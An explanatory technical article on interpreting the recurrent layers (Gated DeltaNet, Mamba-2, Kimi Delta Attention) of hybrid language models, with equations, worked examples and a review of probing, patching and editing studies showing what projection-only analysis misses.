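# Interpreting the recurrent layers of hybrid language models, and what projection-only probing leaves out

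## Hybrid language models and the parts of a recurrent layer

A hybrid language model combines recurrent layers with softmax attention, the central mechanism of the transformer. An attention layer keeps a separate record of every token (a word or piece of a word) it has read. A recurrent layer instead uses each new token to update a fixed-size matrix, the recurrent state, and retrieves information about earlier tokens from that matrix. Most current hybrids have at least three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

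Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, and they developed most of their methods for transformers. Those methods carry over easily to the parts that attention and recurrent layers share, namely the learned matrices, or projections, that turn a layer's input into queries, keys and values, and the one that maps the result back. A recurrent layer also has a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, a decay gate that sets how fast old content fades, a write gate that sets how strongly new content goes in, and a state that holds whatever remains of the past. "Projection-only probing", which is not an established term, here means analysing a recurrent layer through its projection matrices or their outputs, without the convolution, the gates' effect over time or the state. How much this misses depends on what each omitted part computes.

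### Attention, the cache and the residual stream

A language model turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then revises. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Feed-forward layers process each position separately. In large models, they are often mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Only the token-mixing layers move information between positions, and these are the layers that a hybrid model changes.

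In softmax attention, each head (one of several parallel units in the layer) projects the vector at position $t$ into a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares the query with the keys of all positions up to $t$, converts the results into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}\; v_i$$

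Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a query or key. The weights form an attention map, which researchers can inspect to see which earlier tokens a head draws on. The model stores all old keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step of generation.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and the cache grows in proportion to the length. *Olmo Hybrid*, a paper by Merrill, Li and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter hybrid from the Allen Institute for AI, reports how much memory a single layer of each type needs. At 32,000 tokens, an attention layer with 32 key-value heads needs 512 MiB. Letting several query heads share keys and values cuts this to 128 MiB, and a sliding-window layer, which attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens, needs 16 MiB. The recurrent layer in their model needs 1.05 MiB at any length.

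### Why developers replace most attention layers and keep some

The recurrent state can be derived from attention by removing the softmax. A head then returns $\sum_i v_i (k_i^\top q_t)$. Because the query does not depend on $i$, it can move outside the sum, which gives $(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top)\, q_t$. The layer can keep the matrix in parentheses as a running total, $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, and discard each token after adding its contribution. This is the simplest form of linear attention, which the recurrent layers in current models refine.

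This saving limits capacity, because a matrix with $d_k$ columns can hold at most $d_k$ associations whose keys are all orthogonal. Beyond that number, keys overlap, and *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) points out that this interferes with exact retrieval. It is also impossible to remove a single token from the matrix. *TokenGate* (2026), a method that speeds up models by discarding unimportant prompt tokens, could prune the attention layers' KV cache in a Qwen3.5 hybrid, but the recurrent layers up to the point where it selects tokens, which lies within the first three layers, had to keep a state built from the full prompt.

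Hybrid models therefore combine recurrent and attention layers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models with six kinds of linear attention, from purely recurrent stacks to stacks with one attention layer for every three recurrent ones. Recall of specific facts from the context improved as the share of attention grew, while general language-modelling scores hardly changed. They recommend between three and six recurrent layers per attention layer. The models were small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, but the ratios that large developers have since chosen mostly fall in or near the recommended range.

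Hybrids were first built for efficiency, but there is now decent evidence that they are also better models for the same amount of training. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares three 25-billion-parameter models, each trained on 480 billion tokens. The full-attention model averaged 49.9 on nine benchmarks, a hybrid with sliding-window layers 51.2, and a hybrid with recurrent layers 53.8. The recurrent hybrid beat full attention on every benchmark except one of the two for coding. The team cautions that the comparison does not isolate how much each component contributes. Merrill and colleagues built a hybrid that copies their earlier Olmo 3 model as closely as possible, and found that it reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. With the same method of context extension, the hybrid scored 76.9 on a long-context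 test at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, although Olmo 3 was ahead at 4,000 tokens. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers used a sliding window, so this was not a comparison with a pure full-attention model.

By contrast, Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* describes a team that found linear attention adequate on ordinary prompts but poor on reasoning and multi-turn tasks.

### One token through a Gated DeltaNet layer

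Yang and colleagues introduced Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen hybrids and in Olmo Hybrid. A token passes through it as follows.

The layer starts from $x_t$, the normalised residual-stream vector at position $t$. Three projections of $x_t$, $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$, produce the raw query, key and value, and smaller projections produce the gate signals. The layer computes all of these from the current position alone, although $x_t$ may already contain information that earlier layers brought in from other positions.

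Next, the raw query, key and value each pass through the short convolution. In Qwen's models, this replaces the value in each channel (each coordinate of the vector) with a learned weighted sum of that channel's values at the current position and the three before it. The resulting key therefore reflects a short stretch of text rather than a single token. The two signals for decay and writing skip this step.

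The layer then applies a nonlinearity called SiLU, which multiplies each number by its own sigmoid, so large positive numbers pass almost unchanged and large negative ones shrink to nearly zero. Next, it rescales the query and the key to length one (L2 normalisation) but leaves the value alone. This helps numerical stability, but the update also relies on the key having length one, because the matrix $k_t k_t^\top$ then picks out exactly the part of a vector that lies along the key.

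The two gates are single numbers per head. The write gate $\beta_t$ is a sigmoid of a projection of $x_t$ and lies between 0 and 1. The decay gate $\alpha_t$ lies in the same range and comes from another projection of $x_t$ through a slightly longer formula. With these in hand, the head updates its state by the gated delta rule and reads it with the query:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

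$$o_t = S_t q_t$$

The state $S_t$ has $d_v$ rows, one for each coordinate of a value, and $d_k$ columns, one for each coordinate of a key. Yang and colleagues use this layout. The Qwen Team uses the transpose, so the same factors appear in the opposite order in its formulas.

Read from left to right, the first equation takes the old state and shrinks all of it by $\alpha_t$. The bracket then removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of whatever the state holds under the current key and leaves everything under perpendicular keys untouched. The last term writes the new value under the key, with the same strength $\beta_t$. An equivalent form, which the Qwen Team gives, splits the update into three steps and is easier to think with:

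$$S' = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad e_t = v_t - S' k_t, \qquad S_t = S' + \beta_t e_t k_t^\top$$

The product $S' k_t$ is the value the decayed state would return if queried with the current key. The error $e_t$ is the new value minus this returned value, and the head writes only the error. If the decayed state already returns the new value, the error is zero and the token changes nothing beyond the decay.

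In a toy example, the state holds the number 10 under each of two perpendicular keys, A and B. A token arrives with key A and value 2, while $\alpha_t = 0.9$ and $\beta_t = 0.5$. Decay reduces both stored numbers to 9. The state now returns 9 for key A, so the error is 2 − 9 = −7. The update adds half of that error, which leaves 5.5 under A and 9 under B. If both gates were 1, the update would replace the number under A with 2 and leave 10 under B. Real keys are rarely perpendicular, so an edit under one key also changes what the state returns for similar keys.

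Yang and colleagues also describe the rule as a kind of learning that happens as the model reads. The state is a small linear model that maps keys to values, and each token updates it with one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S k_t - v_t \rVert^2$, where $\beta_t$ is the learning rate and $\alpha_t$ acts as weight decay.

The read-out $o_t = S_t q_t$ comes after the write, so it includes the current token. RMS normalisation then divides each head's output by its root mean square. Decay changes the normalised output because it shrinks old content but not new writes. Shrinking the whole read-out by the same factor would leave the normalised output unchanged. An output gate, computed from another projection of $x_t$, then scales each coordinate. Yang and colleagues used SiLU for this gate, and the Qwen Team now prefers a sigmoid. Finally, the output projection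 $W_o$ combines the heads, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

*ArchSpace* (2026) trains a series of models on the Qwen3.5 plan. Their key and value heads have dimension 128, so one head's state is a matrix of 16,384 numbers. In the largest of these models, which has 2.64 billion parameters, each recurrent layer has 16 key heads and 32 value heads, so its state consists of 32 such matrices, or about half a million numbers.

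During training, software splits the text into chunks, processes each chunk with large matrix multiplications, and passes the state only from one chunk to the next. The outputs are mathematically the same as those from processing the text token by token, but most of the intermediate state matrices $S_t$ never exist in memory. A researcher who needs the state after a particular word therefore has to make the computation stop there.

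### Mamba-2 and the other update rules

The main alternative to Gated DeltaNet is Mamba-2, which descends from state-space models, a family with roots in control theory. Written in the same notation, its update is shorter:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

Mamba-2 updates its state only by multiplying it by a decay factor for each head and adding the new value. The update doesn't retrieve what the state already holds under the current key, so a head can remove one association only by letting all of them decay. In the toy example, Mamba-2 would end with 11 under A and 9 under B, because the old 10 under A decays to 9 and the new 2 is added to it.

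| Layer | State update | Decay | Removal under the current key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | $\alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ | one factor per head | no |
| DeltaNet | $S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ | none | yes |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ | one factor per head | yes |
| Kimi Delta Attention | $S_{t-1} D_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ | one factor per key channel | yes |

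Yang and colleagues tested how much these differences matter, using purely recurrent models of 1.3 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. The test hides one key-value pair in a long context and asks for the value. With 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, DeltaNet answered correctly 98.8% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%, so decay hurts recall when the context contains little that needs to be erased. With real essays as filler, at 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2%, Mamba-2 56.2% and DeltaNet 18.6%. When the hidden value was a long random identifier instead of a number, all three did badly at that length, with Gated DeltaNet best at 27.6%, which illustrates why developers keep some attention layers.

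Mamba-1 (2023) gives each channel of the layer its own small state vector, with a separate decay for every entry, whereas Mamba-2 shares a single decay across a whole head. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention keeps the delta rule but replaces the scalar $\alpha_t$ with a diagonal matrix $D_t$, so that each key channel decays at its own rate. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) goes further and splits $\beta_t$ into two vectors, one for how much to erase and one for how much to write. Olmo Hybrid makes a smaller change that is easy to miss in the code: it doubles $\beta_t$ in the removal term. The factor that multiplies old content under the current key can then be negative, so a token can flip the sign of that content. According to Merrill and colleagues, this lets the layer track changing states in ways that transformers cannot. Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear do not double $\beta_t$.

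### How real models arrange the layers

Qwen3.5, the Alibaba model family used most often in this field's experiments, repeats a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. *dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 recurrent and 6 attention layers for the versions with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, and 24 recurrent and 8 attention layers for those with 4 and 9 billion. The 397-billion-parameter version repeats the block 15 times (Raschka, *hybrid attention*).

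IBM's Granite 4.0-H has a much smaller share of attention layers, with 4 among its 40 layers and Mamba-2 in the other 36. Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, puts attention heads and Mamba-2 heads in every block instead of alternating between layer types. Both kinds of head read the same input in parallel, and the block merges their outputs before adding the result to the residual stream. In Qwen3.5 or Granite, a researcher can therefore switch off a recurrent layer and leave every attention layer intact. Switching off a block's mixing layer in Falcon-H1 removes both mechanisms, so a researcher who wants to separate them has to intervene inside the block.

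Some of the largest open-weight models in late 2026 are hybrids. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, was then by far the largest open-weight model, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. It has 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 24 attention layers. The November update, K3.1 Pro, kept the 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and changed the other 24 to sparse attention over at most 2,048 selected tokens at a time. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of open-weight designs, lists the layer counts of many other models.

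| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 (sparse) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 (sparse) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 (sparse) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 |

Still, the field has not converged on hybrid models. In the same catalogue, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.4, Tencent's Hy4 and Mistral's trillion-parameter model have no recurrent layers of this kind. Their developers instead try to reduce the memory and computation that long contexts require, by compressing the cache or attending only to selected tokens. IBM's 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.1, from April 2026, is a plain stack of 64 attention layers. The catalogue also lists Liquid AI's models as "hybrid", but they fall outside the definition used here because they pair attention with short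 convolutions and have no recurrent state.

### Four tools for looking inside

Four methods, all of them also in common use on transformers, do most of the work in the research on these layers.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property, such as the topic of a sentence or the value of a variable, from a model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

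An ablation tests whether a model needs a component by removing it or setting its output to zero and measuring the change in performance. The later layers then receive inputs unlike any they received in training, which may cause some of the drop in performance.

Transplants are more specific. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation or a state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's behaviour changes to match the first. If a model that has read "Paris" answers "Rome" after receiving the state from a run on "Rome", that state carried information about which city the prompt named.

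A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to express an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, or features, from a dictionary that may hold many thousands. Researchers hope that individual features will correspond to things a person can name. An SAE takes a vector as input. The residual stream and the output of a projection are already vectors, but a recurrent state is a matrix, so researchers have to decide how to break it up before training an SAE on it.

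## What projection-only probing can and cannot determine

Work that stops at a layer's projections takes three forms, which lose different amounts of information. Researchers can analyse the weights by multiplying, factorising or comparing the trained matrices, without running the model. They can run the model on a prompt and read the projections' outputs, which are the raw queries, keys, values and gate signals at each token. Or they can read the residual stream, usually with a probe. *What do your logits know?* (2026), a study of how much internal information survives into a model's final word scores, describes probing classifiers as the primary tool for finding out what a representation encodes, and the residual stream as their typical input.

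This section covers reading the residual stream, though that isn't strictly an analysis of projections, because the contents of a recurrent state reach the residual stream only through the layer's output projection. A probe there can detect only what that projection passes on. Below, "projection outputs" means the outputs of the input-side projections. The term excludes the result of the output projection, which depends on the state but raises the same issues as the residual stream because the layer adds it directly to that stream.

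### Why weight products go so far in a transformer

Weight reading earned its reputation on transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, observed that the four projections of an attention head only ever act in pairs. Leaving aside scaling and position, the score between positions $t$ and $i$ is $x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_i$, so the single matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ settles how well any two residual-stream vectors match. Once the head attends to token $i$, the only thing that matters about that token is $W_O W_V x_i$. If $A_{t,i}$ is the attention weight, the head adds

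$$h_t = \sum_{i \le t} A_{t,i}\, W_O W_V\, x_i$$

to the residual stream. One product determines where information comes from and the other determines what moves. To show that this separation is legitimate, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model twice, recording the attention weights on the first run and holding them fixed on the second. If the model has only attention layers, its output scores on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

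In a one-layer model, researchers could multiply each head's two matrices through to the vocabulary and read off which words the head copies. An eigenvalue test indicated that 10 of the 12 heads were mostly copying. Researchers could also find mistakes this way, without running a prompt. For example, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay", because its two matrices can't represent the three-way combination.

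These were toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, and their analysis mostly left out position. Current transformers usually handle position with rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The score then contains $W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K$, where the rotation $R$ depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between the two tokens. Heads can still be analyzed from their weights under this encoding. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, splits the product into a content part and a position part and measures their relative size without running the model. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, a small position part correlated with being an induction head, a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it (rank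 correlations from −0.55 to −0.74). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows that, under mild conditions, one can always build a single query-key matrix per head that gives the right scores, with or without rotary encoding.

Weight reading also works across layers. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares the directions that one head writes to with the directions that later heads read from. In GPT-2 small, some of the strongest overlaps were between heads that other researchers had already connected by running the model on test sentences.

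Even in a transformer, though, weights show only what a head could do. Bento makes this point about the position measure, noting that a head with a large position part may still ignore position on a given input.

### What the recurrence puts between the matrices

Yang and colleagues unroll the gated delta rule into a sum over past tokens in order to derive their training algorithm. Starting from an empty state, the sum is

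$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \beta_i\, v_i\; k_i^\top \Big[\prod_{j=i+1}^{t} \alpha_j\,(I - \beta_j k_j k_j^\top)\Big]\, q_t$$

with the factors in order of $j$ from left to right. In attention, the key of token $i$ meets the query directly. Here a matrix stands between them, and it depends on the keys and gates of every token from $i+1$ to $t$. Rotary encoding also puts a matrix in that place, but one that depends on distance alone, so a researcher can write it down in advance. The bracket above changes with the text. The same two tokens, the same distance apart, with the same vectors and the same projections, can interact strongly in one passage and hardly at all in another.

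Mamba-2 has no removal term, so the bracketed term reduces to a single number, the product of the decay factors since token $i$. This number reduces the magnitude of the query-key product but preserves its sign. In Gated DeltaNet, the sign can change too.

The keys in this formula also differ from $W_K x_i$, because the layer applies the convolution, SiLU and rescaling after $W_K$. Similar steps separate the value projection from $W_O$. So neither $W_Q^\top W_K$ nor $W_O W_V$ is the map the layer applies.

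Some of the relevant parameters don't sit in any projection. The convolution filters are one example and the decay gate has others. *SpectralShift* (2026), a method for extending the usable context of Gated DeltaNet models, gives the gate's formula as

$$\alpha_t = \exp\!\big(-e^{A}\,\mathrm{softplus}(a_t + b)\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the output of the decay projection, softplus is a smooth function that is always positive, and $A$ and $b$ are two separate numbers for each head. Suppose $a_t + b$ stays at zero, where softplus equals about 0.69. A head with $e^{A} = 1$ then halves its old content at every token, while a head with $e^{A} = 0.01$ takes 100 tokens to do so. Both heads could have identical projection matrices. The write gate has no such extras, so anyone who records its projection's output knows $\beta_t$ exactly at that token.

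The projection weights limit what a recurrent layer can read and write. If every input projection sends some direction of $x_t$ to zero, the layer can't respond to that direction, whatever the convolution and gates do afterwards. The layer also can't add anything to the residual stream outside the range of $W_O$. Comparing what one layer writes with what another reads, as Yamagiwa and colleagues do, is therefore still a meaningful way to map possible connections to and from recurrent layers.

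### A two-token example

A head small enough to work out by hand shows how far the products can be from the output. Keys, queries and values have two dimensions, and the text has two tokens:

$$k_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad k_2 = (0.6, 0.8), \quad v_2 = (0, 1), \quad q_2 = (1, 0)$$

The example leaves out SiLU, normalisation (both keys already have length one) and everything after the read-out. With these values, the first coordinate of the output shows how much of token 1's value the head returns, and the second shows how much of token 2's.

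A researcher who has recorded the projection outputs has all five vectors. From the query-key products, $k_1^\top q_2 = 1$ and $k_2^\top q_2 = 0.6$, the researcher would predict an output of $1 \cdot v_1 + 0.6 \cdot v_2 = (1, 0.6)$, which is what plain linear attention would return.

Now apply the gated delta rule with an empty starting state and both gates at 1, so nothing decays and every write is at full strength. Token 1 finds nothing under its key and writes its value there:

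$$S_1 = v_1 k_1^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Token 2's key overlaps with token 1's, so the state already returns something for it, $S_1 k_2 = (0.6, 0)$. The error is $e_2 = v_2 - (0.6, 0) = (-0.6, 1)$, and the head writes that error under $k_2$:

$$S_2 = S_1 + e_2 k_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.36 & -0.48 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

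The query $(1, 0)$ picks out the first column, so the output is $(0.64, 0.6)$. Token 2 has erased about a third of token 1's contribution to the output. It also wrote $(-0.6, 1)$, whereas the projections show its value, $(0, 1)$. *PACE* (2026), a method for storing recurrent states in four bits per number, calls the vector that a token actually writes its "delta value".

The table repeats the calculation with one change at a time. The five projected vectors are the same in every row.

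| Change | State returns for token 2's key | Error written | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0) | (−0.6, 1) | (0.64, 0.6) |
| Decay of 0.5 at token 2 | (0.3, 0) | (−0.3, 1) | (0.32, 0.6) |
| Convolution gives each token the previous token's key | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| State already holds value (0, 1) under key (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.2) | (0.64, 0.12) |

With decay, the head halves token 1's content before token 2 removes part of it, so token 2 now dominates the output. The products, however, rank token 1 well above token 2.

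The convolution causes a larger error. Token 1 has no predecessor, so its key is zero and it stores nothing. Token 2 gets token 1's key, $(1, 0)$, which matches the query perfectly. The head therefore returns token 2's value and nothing from token 1, even though the products rank token 1 first.

In the last row, the older value affects the output even though its key $(0, 1)$ is perpendicular to the query, making their product zero. This happens because token 2's key overlaps with both the older key and the query. The update for token 2 subtracts what the state returns for token 2's key, which includes some of the older value. As a result, the older value contributes to the output with a weight of −0.48, which lowers the second coordinate from 0.6 to 0.12.

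Someone who had also read the filters and gates could have predicted the decay and convolution rows. The last row is harder to predict because its weights, filters, gates and projection outputs at tokens 1 and 2 are the same as the first row's. The two rows differ only in what came before token 1. Real keys have 128 dimensions and may overlap much less than these do, so the example shows that such gaps are possible, but not how large they usually are.

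### The argument that a probe at one position misses the state

The last row contains the general argument in miniature. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. After token $t$, a recurrent layer's response to later inputs depends on its past only through the state $S_t$ and the few recent vectors still in the convolution's window.
2. The input projections at position $t$ are functions of $x_t$ alone.
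3. Two different pasts can lead to the same $x_t$, or to vectors too similar for a probe to tell apart, and still leave different states behind.
4. A probe on the projections at position $t$ then gives the same answer for both pasts, even though the layer will go on to treat the same later inputs differently.

The first two premises follow from the layer's equations, so most of the dispute should be about the third. The third premise is true for the first layer of a Qwen3.5 model, because that layer is recurrent and its input is the embedding of the current token. A given token therefore produces the same raw query, key and value whatever came before it. In later layers, $x_t$ already carries information that earlier layers brought in from other positions, so the premise becomes an empirical claim about particular layers and tasks.

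There is some direct evidence that recurrent states hold information missing from the current input $x_t$. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) redirected Qwen3.5-9B's answer on a lookup task in 99% of cases by transplanting the recurrent state of three layers, whereas transplanting those layers' current input never worked. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that private facts from an early turn of a conversation remained readable in the state of hybrid models after later, unrelated dialogue. This second result supports the claim that states retain old content, but doesn't by itself show that the content was missing from $x_t$.

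*S0 Tuning* (2026), which presents a method for adapting hybrid models, compared probes trained on the recurrent state with probes trained on the residual stream. The probes read task-relevant information about coding problems at the last token of the prompt, after both sources were compressed to 64 dimensions. The best state probe scored 0.93 and the best residual-stream probe 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The compression may have removed more information from the state, since a layer's state is far larger than a residual-stream vector. Still, such a small gap suggests that the residual stream often carries much of what a researcher wants. A probe can miss the state, but how much it misses has to be measured case by case.

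### Could a researcher just recompute the state?

One reply is that the state contains no new information, because it is a deterministic function of the layer's inputs so far. A researcher who records the projection outputs at every position from the start of the text has everything needed to rebuild the state.

This is correct, but rebuilding the state requires applying the convolution filters, SiLU, the normalisation and the two gates in order at every token. That amounts to running the layer, which goes beyond projection-only probing. Leaving out the convolution produces a different state, as in the third row of the table. The software that runs these models already keeps the current state in memory, so it is usually easier to read it from there.

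Such errors can persist even though the convolution reaches back only a few tokens. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond K/V Caches*, tested something close to this in Qwen3.5-9B. They set the convolution's stored history to zero at one point in a text and let the model read on. After four more tokens, they restored either the correct recurrent state or the correct convolution history, in separate runs. Four tokens after that, they compared the model's predictions with those of an undisturbed run, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.007 with the state restored and 0.070 with the convolution history restored. By then new tokens had overwritten all the zeroed entries, but the damage had already passed into the state.

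An approximate state can get numerically closer to the correct one without bringing the model's predictions closer to normal. Cai and colleagues also tried to predict the states of a 27-billion-parameter model from those of a 4-billion-parameter one. One correction cut the reconstruction error from 1.01 to 0.28, but the large model's predictions moved slightly further from their normal values, with KL divergence rising from 0.65 to 0.69. The comparison was exploratory and used 32 documents that the team had also used to choose between methods. Still, it suggests that researchers should check an approximate state by letting the model continue from it.

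The sum over past tokens runs back to the beginning of the text, so projection outputs from only the last thousand tokens of a long document leave out whatever the state held before them. The missing part may matter a good deal in heads whose state decays slowly, and less where decay is fast.

### Doesn't the state reach the residual stream anyway?

A better reply is that residual-stream probes have indirect access to the state, because the recurrent layer reads its state at every token and adds the result to the residual stream.

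Projection-only probing has access to whatever the current query retrieves from the state. The read-out $S_t q_t$ has $d_v$ numbers per head (128 in Qwen3.5), while the state has $d_v \times d_k$ (16,384). In the toy example, the query returned the first column of $S_2$ and left the second, $(-0.48, 0.8)$, unread. If the keys in that example had a third dimension, and neither the query nor the two keys pointed along it, the state could hold any values there and the output would still be $(0.64, 0.6)$. A later token with a different query could then retrieve those values.

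Reading more positions helps recover the state, because each new token brings a new query. If the state stayed fixed, 128 linearly independent queries would reveal all of it. But the state changes with each token, and the text determines which queries occur. Normalisation and the output gate also change the read-out before $W_O$ mixes the heads, and the result is then added to everything else in the residual stream at that position.

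So a residual-stream probe should do well where the model is using the information and worse where it is only storing it. The small gap in *S0 Tuning* fits this, since at the last token of the prompt the model is about to use information about the problem.

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) gave a purely recurrent Mamba-2 model a prompt about which country borders the US state where the Space Needle stands. They tracked the word "Seattle", which the prompt never mentions, using a method that ranks words by how much an internal vector or state makes the model more likely to produce them. In the state of one middle layer, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it also appeared at "Needle", but it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model read "its northern border", then returned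 to first place at the final token. Probing only the residual stream in the middle of the sentence would have suggested that the model had lost track of the city.

Wang and Reid picked this case for illustration, and they report another that goes the opposite way. When the prompt asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became prominent in the residual stream near the end but never entered the state's top 100, so a researcher who read only the state would have missed it. The model still correctly answered 5.

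## What analyses of projections and the residual stream have found

Researchers began applying interpretability methods developed for transformers to recurrent language models in 2024, soon after Mamba-1 had made such models competitive with transformers of similar size. The first models they studied had no attention layers, and the main question was whether the methods would still work. Most did, and later studies of hybrids use them too. In both sets of studies, the methods are good at finding where in a network some information is available, or where it matters, but they rarely show how the recurrence put it there.

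### Where Mamba keeps facts

Transformers seem to recall facts in two stages. When a GPT model processes "Michael Jordan professionally played", early and middle feed-forward layers add facts about Jordan to the residual stream at the last token of his name. Attention in later layers then moves the relevant fact to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "basketball".

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for these stages in a Mamba-1 model with 2.8 billion parameters and no separate feed-forward layers. Each layer projects its input through $W_a$, which feeds the convolution and the recurrence, and through $W_g$, which feeds an output gate that multiplies the result. $W_o$ then maps the product back to the residual stream.

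They located facts with transplants, a technique usually called activation patching, copying one activation at a time from a run on the prompt about Jordan into a run with Pelé's name in its place. The indirect effect of that activation is the share of the lost probability of "basketball" that the copy restores:

$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}$$

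Across 400 facts, copying residual-stream vectors had large effects in early and middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and in late layers at the last token of the prompt. The late effect is unsurprising, because copying there restores most of the finished computation. The effect at the subject's name matches what other researchers had found in GPT models.

Mamba's individual components matched those of transformers less well. The output of the recurrence had large effects only at the end of the prompt, as attention does in transformers. But no Mamba component had large effects only at the subject's name, as feed-forward layers do in transformers. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the components one at a time, blocking the output of $W_o$ impaired the model most at both positions. But this comparison is uneven, because blocking $W_o$ also blocks the recurrence and the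 gate that feed it.

To change facts, they used ROME, which treats a weight matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. ROME adds a rank-one matrix chosen so that, for example, the key for Emmanuel Macron produces a value that makes the model name England as the country he leads. The added matrix has the same form as a write to a recurrent state, but it changes the weights permanently. They tested this on all three projections in every layer, with 2,000 false facts. Edits to any of the three worked in a range of early and middle layers, and edits to $W_o$ worked best overall. Edits to $W_a$ in early layers often failed when the prompt was reworded, while edits to $W_g$ and $W_o$ worked less well after about layer 43 of 64.

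This is good evidence that people can edit a recurrent model's knowledge through its projections. It's weaker evidence about where the original facts were stored, because in earlier work on transformers, which Sen Sharma and colleagues cite, the best places to edit were not always the ones that patching picked out. It also provides little evidence about how well the recurrent state works as a memory. The model learned Jordan's sport in training, so the state only has to carry information about the subject a few tokens forward. The size of the state matters most for a different task, remembering something that appeared only in the prompt.

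A standard way to test whether information flows from one token to another in a transformer is to set a single attention weight to zero. Sen Sharma and colleagues explain that this method does not carry over to Mamba, where each token first passes through a convolution, which mixes it with its neighbours, and then through the nonlinear SiLU. This makes it hard to determine how much of the vector entering the recurrence came from any one token, so researchers cannot cleanly remove that token's contribution.

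They instead used a coarser method, replacing the output of $W_a$ at a chosen token with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. The convolution and the recurrence receive input only through $W_a$, so this stops those layers from passing anything specific about the token to later positions. In tests on 700 facts, blocking the words outside the subject's name, which specify the relation, cut the probability of the right answer by up to 50% in early-middle layers. Blocking the subject lowered this probability in the earliest layers, where the model is presumably combining the parts of names that span several tokens, and in layers 43 to 48, where it passes information about the subject to later tokens.

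Unlike the edits, this experiment supports a claim about recurrence, namely that certain layers carry certain kinds of information to later tokens. It can't show whether the information travelled through the convolution or the state, or which later token received it. A later method, Mamba Knockout, cuts links between individual pairs of tokens by modifying the weights implied by the recurrence.

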